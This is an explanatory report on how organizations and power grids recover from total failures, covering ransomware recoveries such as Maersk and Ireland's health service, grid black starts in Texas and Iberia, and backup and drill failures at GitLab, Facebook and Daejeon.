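Most large organizations manage their office computers through a directory, a central list of users, machines and passwords with rules on who may open what. The most common is Microsoft's Active Directory. Servers called domain controllers hold copies of it and check each person's password at login. A global company may have more than a hundred domain controllers, which constantly copy changes to one another, so a fire in one office would not destroy the directory.

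Keeping copies of the directory on domain controllers at several sites protects against accidents in one place. An attacker who steals a senior administrator's password can use it to attack every domain controller, and often the backups too, because the backups are on the same network and accept the same passwords. Staff may then have no directory and no way to log in to the machines that hold the backups. They can restore the directory only if somebody kept a copy off the network.

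Staff have to rebuild in a certain order because each layer depends on the one below. They start with a few clean computers, cut off from the old network, and a fresh copy of the operating system. They rebuild the directory next, since nearly every other system relies on it to identify users. They must remove any accounts the attackers created and change the passwords, or the attackers can return. They then restore the network services that give each computer an address and let it find the others, and then core servers such as databases and storage. Applications follow, the most urgent first. Users' laptops come last, and staff wipe each one before reconnecting it.

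A company might want to restore its payroll program first because payday is on Friday. The program will not open until its database is running and the directory can verify the payroll clerk's account, so a delay in recovering the directory delays everything that depends on it. If the clerk then connects an old laptop that still carries the malware, the laptop may infect the servers that staff restored the day before.

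### Maersk

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware spread through A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish company that carries about a fifth of the world's shipments. The attackers had hidden it in an update to MeDoc, a program for filing taxes in Ukraine. Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* reports a 2019 talk by Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology. The day before the attack, someone with administrator rights over the whole network had logged in to the company's MeDoc server to take an inventory. NotPetya stole that login and infected 55,000 computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

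According to Banks, the attack destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 1,000 of the company's 1,200 applications and about 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. The server total is smaller than the number he said NotPetya had infected, and he gave a different total in 2025, so the figures are only a rough measure of the loss.

Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, which covers a later talk by Banks, reports that NotPetya did not infect the mainframes, the Linux servers or the main storage network, so staff could recover those systems from backups. But the index to the backups was on an infected server. NotPetya also wrecked Active Directory and its backup. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* reports that the attack corrupted 150 domain controllers.

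One domain controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Banks and Andy Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, both placed it in Lagos, Nigeria. The Cipher Brief placed it in Ghana, as did the journalist Andy Greenberg in a 2018 article for Wired. Greenberg reported that nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the disk to a colleague, who carried it to the recovery center in England. His account is more detailed and would explain why others mention Nigeria, but it conflicts with Banks's memory that a company jet collected the disk in Lagos.

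The rebuild roughly followed the usual order. Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC* lists the steps Banks described. In the first three days, staff designed a new, hardened version of Windows and retrieved the surviving directory. Between the fourth and ninth days, they built 2,000 laptops and rebuilt Active Directory. Banks had planned to send the new Windows build to offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough. Microsoft, IBM and the consultancy Deloitte instead sent it over their own networks to their local offices, where people copied it onto sticks. Sales and support staff learned to set up computers so that technical staff could do other work.

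Banks said 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his 2,000 staff. Deloitte describes its team as more than 130 professionals working in shifts. Banks may have counted everyone who helped at any office, but the gap is too large to treat his number as the size of the core rebuilding team.

In January 2018 Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, work that would normally take six months. Banks later said that the business needed three months to come fully back online. Both can be true, because a reinstalled server may still lack its data or its links to other systems. Powell criticized the early stage of the recovery. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* quotes him as saying that nine days to recover a directory "isn't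 good enough" and that a company should aim for 24 hours.

Maersk's ships kept sailing, but the company did not know what was in many of its containers. The day after the attack it could not take new orders, and some of its 76 port terminals became congested, according to Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017). Employees used their own phones to form WhatsApp groups that matched how they normally worked, and they gave priority to refrigerated cargo. For four weeks, port authorities let Maersk move goods without customs clearance and file the papers later. According to Banks, they allowed this because Maersk had been open about the attack, so they knew why the papers were missing.

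He also said that 95 percent of containers arrived on time. That figure probably excludes cargo that customers could not book. Snabe said volumes had fallen by 20 percent, which better indicates how much the workarounds could replace.

FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market* notes that Maersk's annual report put the loss at $250 million to $300 million. In 2019, Banks put lost revenue at $350 million. In 2025, Banks put the cost of the attack and recovery at $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The annual report's figure is the most reliable because Maersk published it in its formal accounts soon after the attack. Banks's higher figure may include spending on better systems that Maersk would have needed anyway.

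### Norsk Hydro

In March 2019 ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer with about 35,000 employees. The company refused to pay and switched many plants to manual operation. That summer the BBC reported that retired workers had returned to some plants to help colleagues run production lines the old way, and that other lines had to stop.

A week after the attack, Hydro said that most of its extrusions business, which makes shaped aluminum parts, was running at 70 to 80 percent of normal output. Its building products unit, however, was almost at a standstill. An experienced operator who knows a press can set it by hand, but the information about which customer had ordered which shape was in the computers.

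*Recovering Active Directory from Current Threats*, a document from Semperis, which sells recovery software, estimates Hydro's recovery cost at $70 million. Neither the cost nor the output figures show how much the retired workers contributed. Their help shows that some of the knowledge survived outside both the computers and the current workforce. That help also depended on machines that still had manual controls, because a retired operator could do little in a plant since rebuilt to run only by computer.

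### Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services, with 54 acute hospitals and more than 70,000 computers and other devices. At about one in the morning on May 14, 2021, criminals who had been inside its network for eight weeks launched the Conti ransomware. The HSE shut down all its systems to contain the damage, so staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. They went back to pen and paper, fax machines and face-to-face meetings. The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 hospitals canceled services, including surgery and radiotherapy.

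The HSE's board commissioned an independent review from PwC, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which relied on interviews and the HSE's documents and did not verify everything. The review found that the HSE had no list of its most important clinical systems in order of priority, so the recovery teams could not begin with the most urgent ones. The HSE began producing a register of its computer equipment only after the attack. The army, the national cybersecurity agency and outside companies helped to organize the recovery.

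The government refused to pay the ransom, but the attackers released the decryption key anyway on May 20. PwC thought recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without it. The HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, so without the key it would probably also have lost a significant amount of data.

Recovery was slow even with the decryption key. The HSE had its main directory back within days, but a month after the attack it had decrypted only about 47 percent of its servers and restored about half of its applications. By September 21, more than four months after the attack, it had recovered every server and 1,075 of 1,087 applications. Decrypting a file takes little time, but staff also had to clean and check each machine and reconnect the machines in the right order.

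PwC did not calculate the cost of the improvements it recommended, but expected it to be several times what the HSE was spending on technology and resilience at the time. The HSE expected to raise its annual IT operating budget from €82 million to €140 million in 2022.

PwC also found that the units arguably best able to keep treating patients were those that still used paper records, and took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernize. That is reasonable, since digital records have large benefits on ordinary days, but modernizing those units will also remove the method that helped them cope. Their staff managed without preparing for a cyberattack because paper was already part of their normal work. Once they switch to screens, they will need practice to keep the old method, like the navigators who stopped using sextants.

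Keeping records on paper also creates work later. Months after the attack, PwC was still urging the HSE to reconcile the medical data that staff had recorded by temporary means. A test result on a loose sheet helps the doctor who wrote it, but unless someone adds it to the main record, the next doctor may be misled.

### The British Library

On October 28, 2023, a criminal group called Rhysida copied about 600 gigabytes of the British Library's files, encrypted data and destroyed servers. The library did not pay a ransom. It reported in *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) that it had secure copies of its digital collections and the records describing them, but that the attackers had destroyed much of the equipment needed to use them.

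The library could not restore several major systems in their old form, including its main library system, which handled cataloguing and requests for books. Suppliers no longer sold or supported some of the software, and other programs would not run on the new, more secure equipment. The library called its reliance on old systems the main reason recovery would take so long.

Staff kept the British Library's buildings open after the attack. *Inside the British Library's three years of chaos* (Kersley, 2026) describes how the attack caught a skeleton weekend crew with no senior staff on site, and how workers then took requests on paper slips. In March 2024 readers could still use only about half of the physical collection, partly because the automated vaults at the library's northern site in Boston Spa were out of service and staff could not reach the shelves to fetch books by hand.

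The British Library restored a searchable version of its main catalogue after 11 weeks. In December 2023 it started an 18-month program to build permanent replacements, and in its 2024 report it expected the basic infrastructure by mid-April. In November 2025 it was still rebuilding that infrastructure "from the bottom up", according to the library's *Restoring our services* (2025). Its new catalogue was due that December, more than two years after the attack. In September 2026 the Museums Association's *New leadership for British Library as cyber attack recovery continues* (2026) described the recovery as still unfinished. The public archive of British websites came back on October 26, 2026. Staff had recovered the data but had to build the systems for viewing it from scratch, and readers could search only material from before December 2022, according to the library's *UK Web Archive restored*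 (2026).

The cost of the attack is hard to separate from that of improvements the British Library had already planned. By March 2024 the library estimated its losses at £1.6 million, including £1 million in lost income, according to Civil Society's *British Library to renew entire IT system* (2024). A press estimate that January had put the cost of recovery at up to £7 million. A later contract for a new system to preserve digital collections was worth £2.9 million including tax, according to the British Library's *Digital Preservation Repository* (2025). The library therefore spent part of its three years replacing aging systems, a job it had put off, and a smaller part repairing the attackers' damage.

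### Recent attacks and recovery times

Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025 and began restarting production only in early October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades such events, estimated the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, including losses at suppliers and dealers. A modern car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, so Jaguar Land Rover could probably do much less work by hand than some of Hydro's plants could.

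The Queens Public Library in New York recovered much faster. An attack on November 4, 2026 took out its Wi-Fi, public computers and digital collections. By November 23 it had restored nearly all its services (Heyward 2026, *Queens Public Library restores most services nearly 3 weeks after ransomware attack*). Every branch stayed open, and staff sometimes wrote down borrowers' names and books by hand. The library was still investigating whether the attackers had taken personal information.

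These times run from the day of each attack:

| Organization | Early milestone | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | Directory rebuilt after 9 days | Fully back online after about 3 months |
| Irish health service | Half of applications back after 1 month | 99 percent back after just over 4 months |
| British Library | Searchable catalogue after 11 weeks | Recovery unfinished after nearly 3 years |
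| Queens Public Library | Not reported | Nearly all services back after 19 days |

The recovery times are weak evidence of which staff worked better, because the organizations measured recovery differently and the attackers did not destroy the same amount at each. Maersk reported when the business was running, the HSE counted applications, and the two libraries counted services for the public. Size clearly does not explain the times, since Maersk was far larger than the British Library and recovered much sooner. Maersk could bring in thousands of outsiders and replace its machines with new equivalents, while the library had to find substitutes for software that no longer existed.

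### Luck, preparation and memory

Luck shortened the two largest recoveries. Banks estimated that the disk from West Africa saved Maersk as much as four weeks, and the Irish health service got its decryption key from its attackers. Neither organization had arranged for this help or could expect it again. A company that uses the Maersk episode to estimate its own recovery time should therefore add those four weeks, unless it keeps an offline copy of its directory. A drill should likewise not rely on anything that would survive only by accident.

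Some of the preparation was deliberate, but much of it was done for other purposes. Maersk's good plans for trouble with ships and ports helped it protect refrigerated cargo, but Banks said it had no plan for losing all its computers worldwide. The British Library had approved and bought new equipment before the attack, and its payroll and email kept working because outside companies ran them in the cloud. The Irish vaccination system also ran in the cloud and escaped the attack. Cloud services helped because they were separate from the damaged network, an advantage that disappears if an attacker obtains a login that works on both.

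People's memory helped most with physical work. Workers could run an aluminum press, treat a patient or hand over a book with little more than skill and paper, though they got less done and made more mistakes. They could not show a reader an archived website by hand, and Maersk's staff could not have remembered what was in millions of containers. Organizations that plan to fall back on manual work need to check which tasks are themselves digital. They also need to know how long the fallback can last, since the Irish hospitals' backlog of paper grew every day they used it.

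Banks advised keeping the plan for continuing the business with no technology at all separate from the plan for bringing the technology back. Maersk had merged them, which let planners assume that some computers would still work. The British Library drew a similar lesson and recommended regular practice for a total outage, in addition to plans for individual systems.

### What these episodes can prove

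A planned recovery test usually starts with a working phone list, a known cause and an agreed end. Maersk's staff had none of these, so Banks had an assistant copy phone numbers onto paper and sent analysts to a café to find out whether Maersk was the target. The British Library's crisis team met by WhatsApp video because it had no email. Real attacks are stronger evidence than most drills because they also affect things that nobody thought to include in a test. Few organizers would think to disable the backup index or check whether shops had enough USB sticks.

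The public cases are a poor sample of all attacks. Powell believed that NotPetya had damaged about 600 companies and that two large American ones had suffered more than Maersk, but he would not name those two. Databarracks, a company that sells backup services, says in *Lessons from the British Library cyber incident review* that some insurers have told victims not to speak publicly. Public bodies face more pressure to explain themselves, which may be why two of the most detailed accounts come from a health service and a national library.

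The people who tell these stories also have reasons to shape them, since a company that recovered well gains customers' trust by describing it. Much of the Maersk account comes from conference talks by executives, one of whom joined after the attack, and some of the numbers changed over eight years. A company that went out of business has nobody left to write a report, and one that restored everything from backups over a weekend has little to tell. Because these cases are missing, the published ones cannot give a reliable average recovery time, and it is not clear whether they make recovery look harder or easier than it usually is.

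## Restarting a power grid from nothing: black start

When a whole power grid shuts down, its operators lose the electricity they need to restart it, since most power stations cannot start without outside power. Staff rebuilding a company after a cyberattack, by contrast, can buy laptops and hire consultants because the world outside their network still works.

A large steam power station needs electricity for the pumps that move water, the fans that blow air into the boiler, and the pumps that keep oil flowing through the bearings. A coal plant also has to grind its fuel. The generator needs a current in its magnets before it can produce power. All this can take several megawatts, which the station normally draws from the grid. A nuclear plant needs power even after it shuts down, because pumps must keep cooling the reactor. It has diesel generators for this, but grid operators still try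 to restore its outside supply quickly.

Black start means restarting a grid after a total shutdown without drawing power from outside it. It relies on the few generating units that can start alone. In many hydroelectric stations, a battery or small diesel engine provides enough power to open the water gates, and the falling water then turns the turbines. Some gas turbines can also start from a diesel engine. The American definition, which the federal energy regulator discussed when it proposed new restoration rules (FERC, 2010), also covers units that can keep running when the grid around them fails.

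### From one turbine to a whole grid

Operators first open switches across the dead grid so that the first live line does not have to supply a whole city. The crew of a black start unit then brings the unit up to speed and energizes a bus, the set of metal bars in a substation that the lines connect to.

From there the operators extend a live route, called a cranking path, to a larger plant that cannot start on its own. A long high-voltage line with almost nothing connected to it tends to raise the voltage, and the small generator has to counteract this. If the voltage goes too high, protective equipment disconnects the line and the operators must try again. Once the path reaches the larger plant, it supplies power for the pumps and fans, and the crew can start the boiler, which may take hours.

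Meanwhile, the first unit needs customers, because most generators run unsteadily with almost no load. The operators connect a few neighborhoods at a time and watch the frequency, the number of cycles the current completes each second (50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America). The frequency falls when customers take more power than the generators produce and rises when they take less. Usually one unit adjusts its output to correct the frequency while the others hold theirs steady.

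Operators usually build several islands at once, each a live area cut off from the rest of the grid. Before joining two, they match the voltage, the frequency and the timing of the cycles. If they close the switch at the wrong moment, the surge can disconnect both islands or damage the generators. A larger island can take on larger blocks of customers, so restoration speeds up as the islands grow.

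An invented example shows why operators cannot hurry the early steps. A hydroelectric unit that can produce 100 megawatts is supplying 20 megawatts to an island at 50 hertz. Its spinning parts store 400 megajoules. When demand rises, its gates take four seconds to open far enough to meet it, and power increases evenly over that time. An operator connects another 40 megawatts of demand. At first the spinning parts supply all the extra power, which slows them by 2.5 hertz per second (50 × 40, divided by 2 × 400). After about 1.2 seconds the frequency reaches 47.5 hertz, and the protective equipment in this example disconnects the generator. The island goes dark because the unit could not deliver its 80 megawatts of spare capacity fast enough.

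If the operator connects 5 megawatts instead, the frequency drops to about 49.4 hertz before the gates catch up. The unit then brings it back to 50, and the operator can connect the next block.

Operators also have to guess how much power each block will use. After several hours without power, heaters and refrigerators all switch on together, so a neighborhood that normally takes 5 megawatts might take 10. In the example, that would double the drop in frequency. Rooftop solar panels, by contrast, reconnect by themselves some time after the power returns, so a neighborhood that was using power may start to supply it, and operators can't turn that supply down from the control room.

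### What the rules make operators test

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the United States and much of Canada, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they become binding in the United States. In a 2025 filing, FERC listed the third versions of NERC's two restoration standards as approved.

NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* requires each transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in an area, to keep an approved restoration plan in its main and backup control rooms. At least once every five years, the operator must verify that the plan would work, including that the black start units could power the cranking paths and supply the first customers. It may do this by analyzing real events, running computer simulations or testing, so the verification doesn't require a physical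 test.

Black start units must pass a live test at least once every three calendar years. AESO's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* (2023), the version of the standard that applies in the Canadian province of Alberta, requires the crew to start the unit while it is isolated from the grid, then use it to energize a bus. The test can be less demanding. The previous version, NERC's *EOP-005-2*, let a company that could not energize a bus during the test "affirm" that the unit would be able to.

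Some operators go further and energize part of a cranking path to the next plant. They do not test the whole sequence live, because they would first have to black out their customers, so staff practice it on simulators and in exercises. A second standard, NERC's *System Restoration Coordination*, covers the regional coordinators who oversee the transmission operators. It requires them to have their own plans and prepare their staff, and NERC expects them to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

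The live tests therefore cover the first step, and simulation covers nearly everything after it, including the long period when an island is small and can easily collapse. A simulation can show whether a plan is possible only if it accurately models how each generator, protective device and neighborhood will behave.

Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard sets deadlines for restoring supply, which NERC's standards do not. By the end of December 2026, the national system operator must be able to restore 60 percent of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. These targets work like recovery time objectives, but the operator can check them only with a model until Britain has a total blackout. Britain cannot synchronize with a neighbor's grid because all its cables to other countries carry direct current.

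### Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to needing a black start in the early hours of February 15, 2021. Severe cold had disabled many power stations while people were turning up their heating. The grid's frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz and stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, many of the remaining generators could have disconnected automatically to avoid damage. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, prevented this by cutting power to customers, eventually shedding about 20,000 megawatts of demand.

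ERCOT had 28 black start units for restarting the grid after a collapse. A joint FERC and NERC inquiry published that November found that 82 percent had an outage, lost output or failed to start at some point during the event. These problems did not all happen at once, so the figure does not show how many units ERCOT could have used at the worst moment. But a restoration plan relies on particular units in particular places, and a cranking path cannot be used if the unit at its start will not run.

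The frozen equipment and natural gas shortages that disabled ordinary power stations also affected the black start units. Some of the wells and compressors that supply the gas run on grid electricity, so a gas-fired unit can pass every test of starting without the grid and still depend on the grid for fuel, unless the station stores some on site.

A black start test cuts a generating unit off from grid power but leaves the gas supply and the weather as they are that day. Operators also usually test units one at a time, which cannot reveal whether a single cause might disable most of them in the same week. Even frequent tests would not show what would happen in a severe freeze unless some took place during one.

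### The Iberian blackout of April 28, 2025

ERCOT kept its grid from collapsing in 2021, so nobody learned how its black start units would have performed together. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely at 12:33 p.m. Spanish time on April 28, 2025.

In Spain the voltage had risen out of control. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) put the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, everything the two grids were supplying. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the official page of ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, called it the most severe blackout on the continent's power system in over 20 years. A panel of 49 experts, led by two people from unaffected operators, investigated it for almost a year and published its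 final report in March 2026.

The operators still had their power stations, lines, control rooms, staff and plans. The Spanish government's June 2025 report found no evidence of a cyberattack, so the staff could trust their computers, unlike Maersk's staff. They had to restore a working system rather than rebuild one. This was difficult because they had to do it in the right order and keep the partly restored grid running at each stage.

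Spain's plan divided the country into seven zones, each with hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power, and also used the lines to France and Morocco. Spain began with power from its neighbors and added black starts afterward, according to the panel's factual report as summarized in Gouverneur's (2025) slides, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*. Portugal borders only Spain, so it had to begin with its own two black start plants, the Castelo do Bode dam and the gas-fired station at Tapada do Outeiro.

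The times below come from the Spanish government's report and from the early chronology by ENTSO-E (2025), all on Spanish time:

| Time | Step | Since the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | France sends power to a substation in the Basque Country | 11 minutes |
| 13:04 | Morocco sends power to southern Spain | 31 minutes |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power | 2 hours 13 minutes |
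| 15:14 | First fuel-burning unit connects in Spain | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese plant succeeds in its black start | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| 17:26 | Second Portuguese plant succeeds | 4 hours 53 minutes |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power to Portugal | 6 hours 3 minutes |
| 19:53 | Catalonia's island joins the Basque one | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | 11 hours 49 minutes |
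| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | About 15½ hours |
| 07:00 | Spain has restored 99.95 percent of demand | 18 hours 27 minutes |

Most customers got their power back late in the process. At 13:07 Spain connected its first block of demand, 31 megawatts in the border town of Irún, which was about a thousandth of what it had lost. About half of Spain's demand was back by late evening, 10 or 11 hours after the collapse. By then the operators had joined the main power islands and connected about 20 fuel-burning units.

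### Black starts that failed

The Spanish government reported that several power plants legally required to start without outside power could not do so stably. They rejoined the grid only after receiving power from another electrical island, usually one connected to France or Morocco, and this slowed the assembly of the main network.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the expert panel's final report, lists some of the places where attempts to restart from local plants failed: Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, the Levante on the east coast, Toledo and Andalusia. These fall within five of the seven zones in Spain's plan. According to Power Peak Digest's summary of the earlier factual report, eight black start islands were running in Spain by 15:30, so some attempts in those zones may have worked for a while, or at one plant but not another.

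Portugal's two black-start plants started only after earlier attempts had failed. If the first attempt at each had succeeded, Portugal would probably have had a live grid hours before Spain could help.

The panel also found that operators had trouble keeping islands stable because they could not control some of the renewable generation in them. In the small island of the worked example, a few megawatts of unexpected solar power would matter as much as a few megawatts of unexpected demand. The collapse happened soon after noon on a sunny day, when solar output was high.

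Communication failures caused further delay. The transmission operators' own phone systems kept working, but voice links failed at some generators and at some distribution companies, which deliver power to homes. Several distribution companies also could not switch substations remotely, even after power had returned, and had to send crews by road. A test in which one crew starts one generator with working phones would not reveal either fault.

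### What France and Morocco contributed

Help from neighboring countries greatly sped up Spain's recovery. When operators connect an island to the continental grid, it shares the frequency of a system with hundreds of gigawatts of generation. A 40-megawatt block that would have collapsed the island in the worked example barely changes that frequency. France sent power through the Basque Country from 12:44 and through Catalonia from 13:35, and a direct-current link added more from 15:59.

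Morocco supplied 100 megawatts to southern Spain, but the connection failed at 14:34 and operators had to restart the southern island. They did not release the Moroccan support until 02:18 the next morning.

Portugal's recovery gives some idea of what a country can do alone. It had no live grid of its own for more than three and a half hours, while Spain received power from France in 11 minutes. After Spain connected the first line, Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid in less than six hours. Outside help appears to speed up restoration, although Portugal's grid is smaller than Spain's and its two plants had already done some of the restoration when the Spanish power arrived.

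A country that bases its recovery plan on the Iberian restoration times should therefore ask who could send it power. Texas could not have counted on similar help, because its grid has only a few small links to its neighbors.

### How long it took and who judged it

Spain's transmission grid was complete at about 04:00, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, said that 99.95 percent of demand was back by 07:00. The Spanish government's report gives 14:36, about 26 hours after the collapse, as the time when supply was fully restored and the operators ended the state of emergency. Spain and Portugal would have met Britain's targets whichever of these times is taken as the end of the recovery.

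The cost of restoring power is hard to separate from the cost of the blackout. Spain's main employers' association estimated the economic loss at €1.6 billion, nearly all of it from the hours without power.

Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called the recovery "quite rapid" but wanted more black start tests and telecommunications that would keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). The panel was fairly independent, though it included experts from the affected operators. It had trouble getting data from some Spanish companies.

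### How well unit tests predicted performance

European rules already require companies that provide black start to test their units at least every three years, so the failures in Spain and Portugal suggest that a recent pass is a poor guide to performance in a real blackout. Outsiders cannot calculate how poor from the public record, because the published report leaves out the details of individual plants and they cannot compare each plant's last test with what it did that afternoon. The Spanish committee asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish the data they had supplied, and only one agreed outright.

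Citing the final report, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reported that some units did not start at all. Routine tests are designed to catch that fault, but they may have missed it because crews usually know the date of a test and can prepare. Other units evidently started but could not keep an island running, which the standard test hardly examines. Energizing a bus takes very little power, whereas a unit in a real restoration has to adjust its output as each block of customers connects or disconnects, control the voltage on long unloaded lines and cope with solar panels switching themselves on.

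To address this second gap, the panel recommended realistic tests of both black start and island operation every three years. The tests should include different ways of running the generator and use real loads, such as the pumps at hydroelectric stations or large batteries. Pumps are a useful substitute for customer demand because a crew can switch them on and off in blocks without risking anybody's supply. Digital Substation added that the panel wanted new tests after significant changes to voltage regulators or protective equipment, since an earlier pass would apply only to the old configuration.

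The panel also wanted transmission operators, distribution companies and large users of the grid to train together at least every three years on connecting customers, joining islands and choosing which unit controls the frequency. A power station can't practice these steps alone because they depend on several companies acting together. But the panel's recommendations are voluntary, and its mandate doesn't include monitoring whether anyone follows them.

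The unit tests are still useful. Without them, more plants might have failed, and operators would have learned about faulty batteries or seized gates during the blackout. But the tests are better evidence that a machine can start than that a grid can recover. The same limit applies when a computing company tests the backup of one server. Spain's plan worked despite its failures because it had seven zones and two live neighbors, so no single plant was essential. Portugal had two plants and no live neighbor for the first six hours, so each failed attempt delayed the whole country.

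## Recovery drills that gave false assurance

Black start tests of single generating units could not show how the Spanish and Portuguese grids would recover as a whole, and drills for computer systems often have similar gaps. Some organizations make backups for years and never restore one. Others practice losing one building but never the network that links them all. Many organizations plan a drill and then skip it. When a drill does take place, the participants may know the scenario in advance, or the organizers may announce the date and put their best people on duty.

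### Backups that nobody had restored

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On January 31, 2017, heavy load stopped its main database server from copying changes to a second server. To restart the copying, an engineer had to empty the data folder on the second server, but ran the delete command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped the command after a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

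The company had four protections in place, and GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains how each one turned out:

| Protection | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export of the database to Amazon's storage service | The storage was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots by Microsoft's cloud service | Nobody had switched them on for the database servers |
| Live copy on the second server | Engineers had already wiped it while trying to repair the copying |
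| Daily snapshot for a staging system, where staff try out changes | It worked, but was almost 24 hours old |

The export had failed because the program that made it was an older version than the database. Each failure triggered an error email, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked a required signature. Staff had left the disk snapshots off because they assumed the other protections were enough. A single attempt to restore the database onto a spare machine would have shown that the storage was empty.

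The only protection that worked was the routine that copied data to the staging system. Developers used that system every day, so they would have noticed if the data had stopped arriving. But nobody had designed it for recovery. Its disks were cheap and slow, and copying the data back took about 18 hours. The routine also deleted webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other programs about events on the site, so engineers had to recover those from a separate copy.

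GitLab.com was down for about 18 hours and lost around six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The code itself was stored elsewhere and survived. The loss would have covered nearly four times as many hours if an engineer had not taken an extra snapshot that afternoon for an unrelated experiment. Maersk was similarly lucky that one of its domain controllers survived.

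GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for doing so. It planned to appoint an owner, take snapshots every hour, test restores automatically and publish the age of its backups on a public page. Ten days after the accident, that page showed exports that were three days old, because staff had suspended exports while rebuilding the spare servers. The page is useful, but the automatic restore tests were the more important change because a recent backup can still be unusable.

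### The failure Facebook had never simulated

In its "storm" exercises, Facebook switched off a service, a data center or an entire region to see how the rest would perform. On October 4, 2021, it lost its backbone, the network of cables that connects all its data centers, and its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*).

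Facebook (2021) explained that during routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the capacity of its backbone network. A bug in an auditing tool let the command through, and it disconnected the entire backbone. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook. The company had designed these servers to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach a data center, which is sensible when one site has a fault, but losing the backbone made them all withdraw at once.

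Facebook still had its data, machines and staff, but the staff could not reach the machines remotely. Their normal remote access and the separate emergency network were both down, and many of the tools they used to investigate faults depended on the same address system. The company sent engineers to the data centers, where security measures slowed their access to the buildings and then to the equipment. A storm drill that takes down one region could not have exposed this problem, because engineers can work through the regions still running.

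The storm drills did help with the restart. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and bringing everything back at once could have damaged electrical systems or crashed services under a surge of users. Engineers increased the load gradually, as they had practiced, and had no further systemwide failures. Grid operators face a similar problem when they reconnect customers.

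The company admitted that it had never run a storm drill that simulated the loss of the whole backbone, and said it would look for ways to do so. It also judged that strict security was worth a slower recovery. That may well be right, but without a drill the company could not know how much slower the recovery would be.

### Scripted attacks and chosen teams

In June 2003, guards at Y-12, the plant that later struggled to make FOGBANK, did so well against mock attackers that officials suspected a leak. The Department of Energy's inspector general reported in *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) that two of the guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, and called the results unreliable. Guards also told the inspectors that in earlier drills, going back to the 1980s, managers had replaced scheduled participants with better-prepared colleagues.

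These were security drills, but the people running a recovery drill have the same temptation to cheat, especially if their budgets or jobs depend on the result. Even when nobody cheats, a script can mislead, because participants may learn to handle only the failures they rehearse, as the airline pilots in the NASA simulator study may have done.

Staff who know a drill's date can prepare for it, but real failures often happen when few people are at work, as the attacks on Ireland's health service and the British Library did. A drill held on a weekday morning, with every expert warned, therefore tests recovery only under the best conditions.

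### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a battery caught fire in a server room at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon. The fire destroyed the room and 96 government systems. Staff shut down the rest of the center, which stopped all 709 systems there and, with them, many government websites and local offices' services. After a 2022 fire at a private data center, workers had been moving batteries away from the servers to reduce the risk of fire.

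The country's Board of Audit and Inspection reported a year later that the center had excluded the Interior Ministry's G-Drive, where officials kept their work files, and a National Fire Agency data store from its backups because they were large and unstructured. The Herald Business report *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”* (김, 2026) states that both are permanently lost. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* put the lost work files at 858 terabytes. Another 237 systems kept their backups in the same room as the originals, so a single fire could destroy both.

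Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, and staff used just seven of these in the recovery. The other 47 did not necessarily fail, since some may have served systems whose own rooms were undamaged. According to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, none of the 96 destroyed systems had a disaster recovery system.

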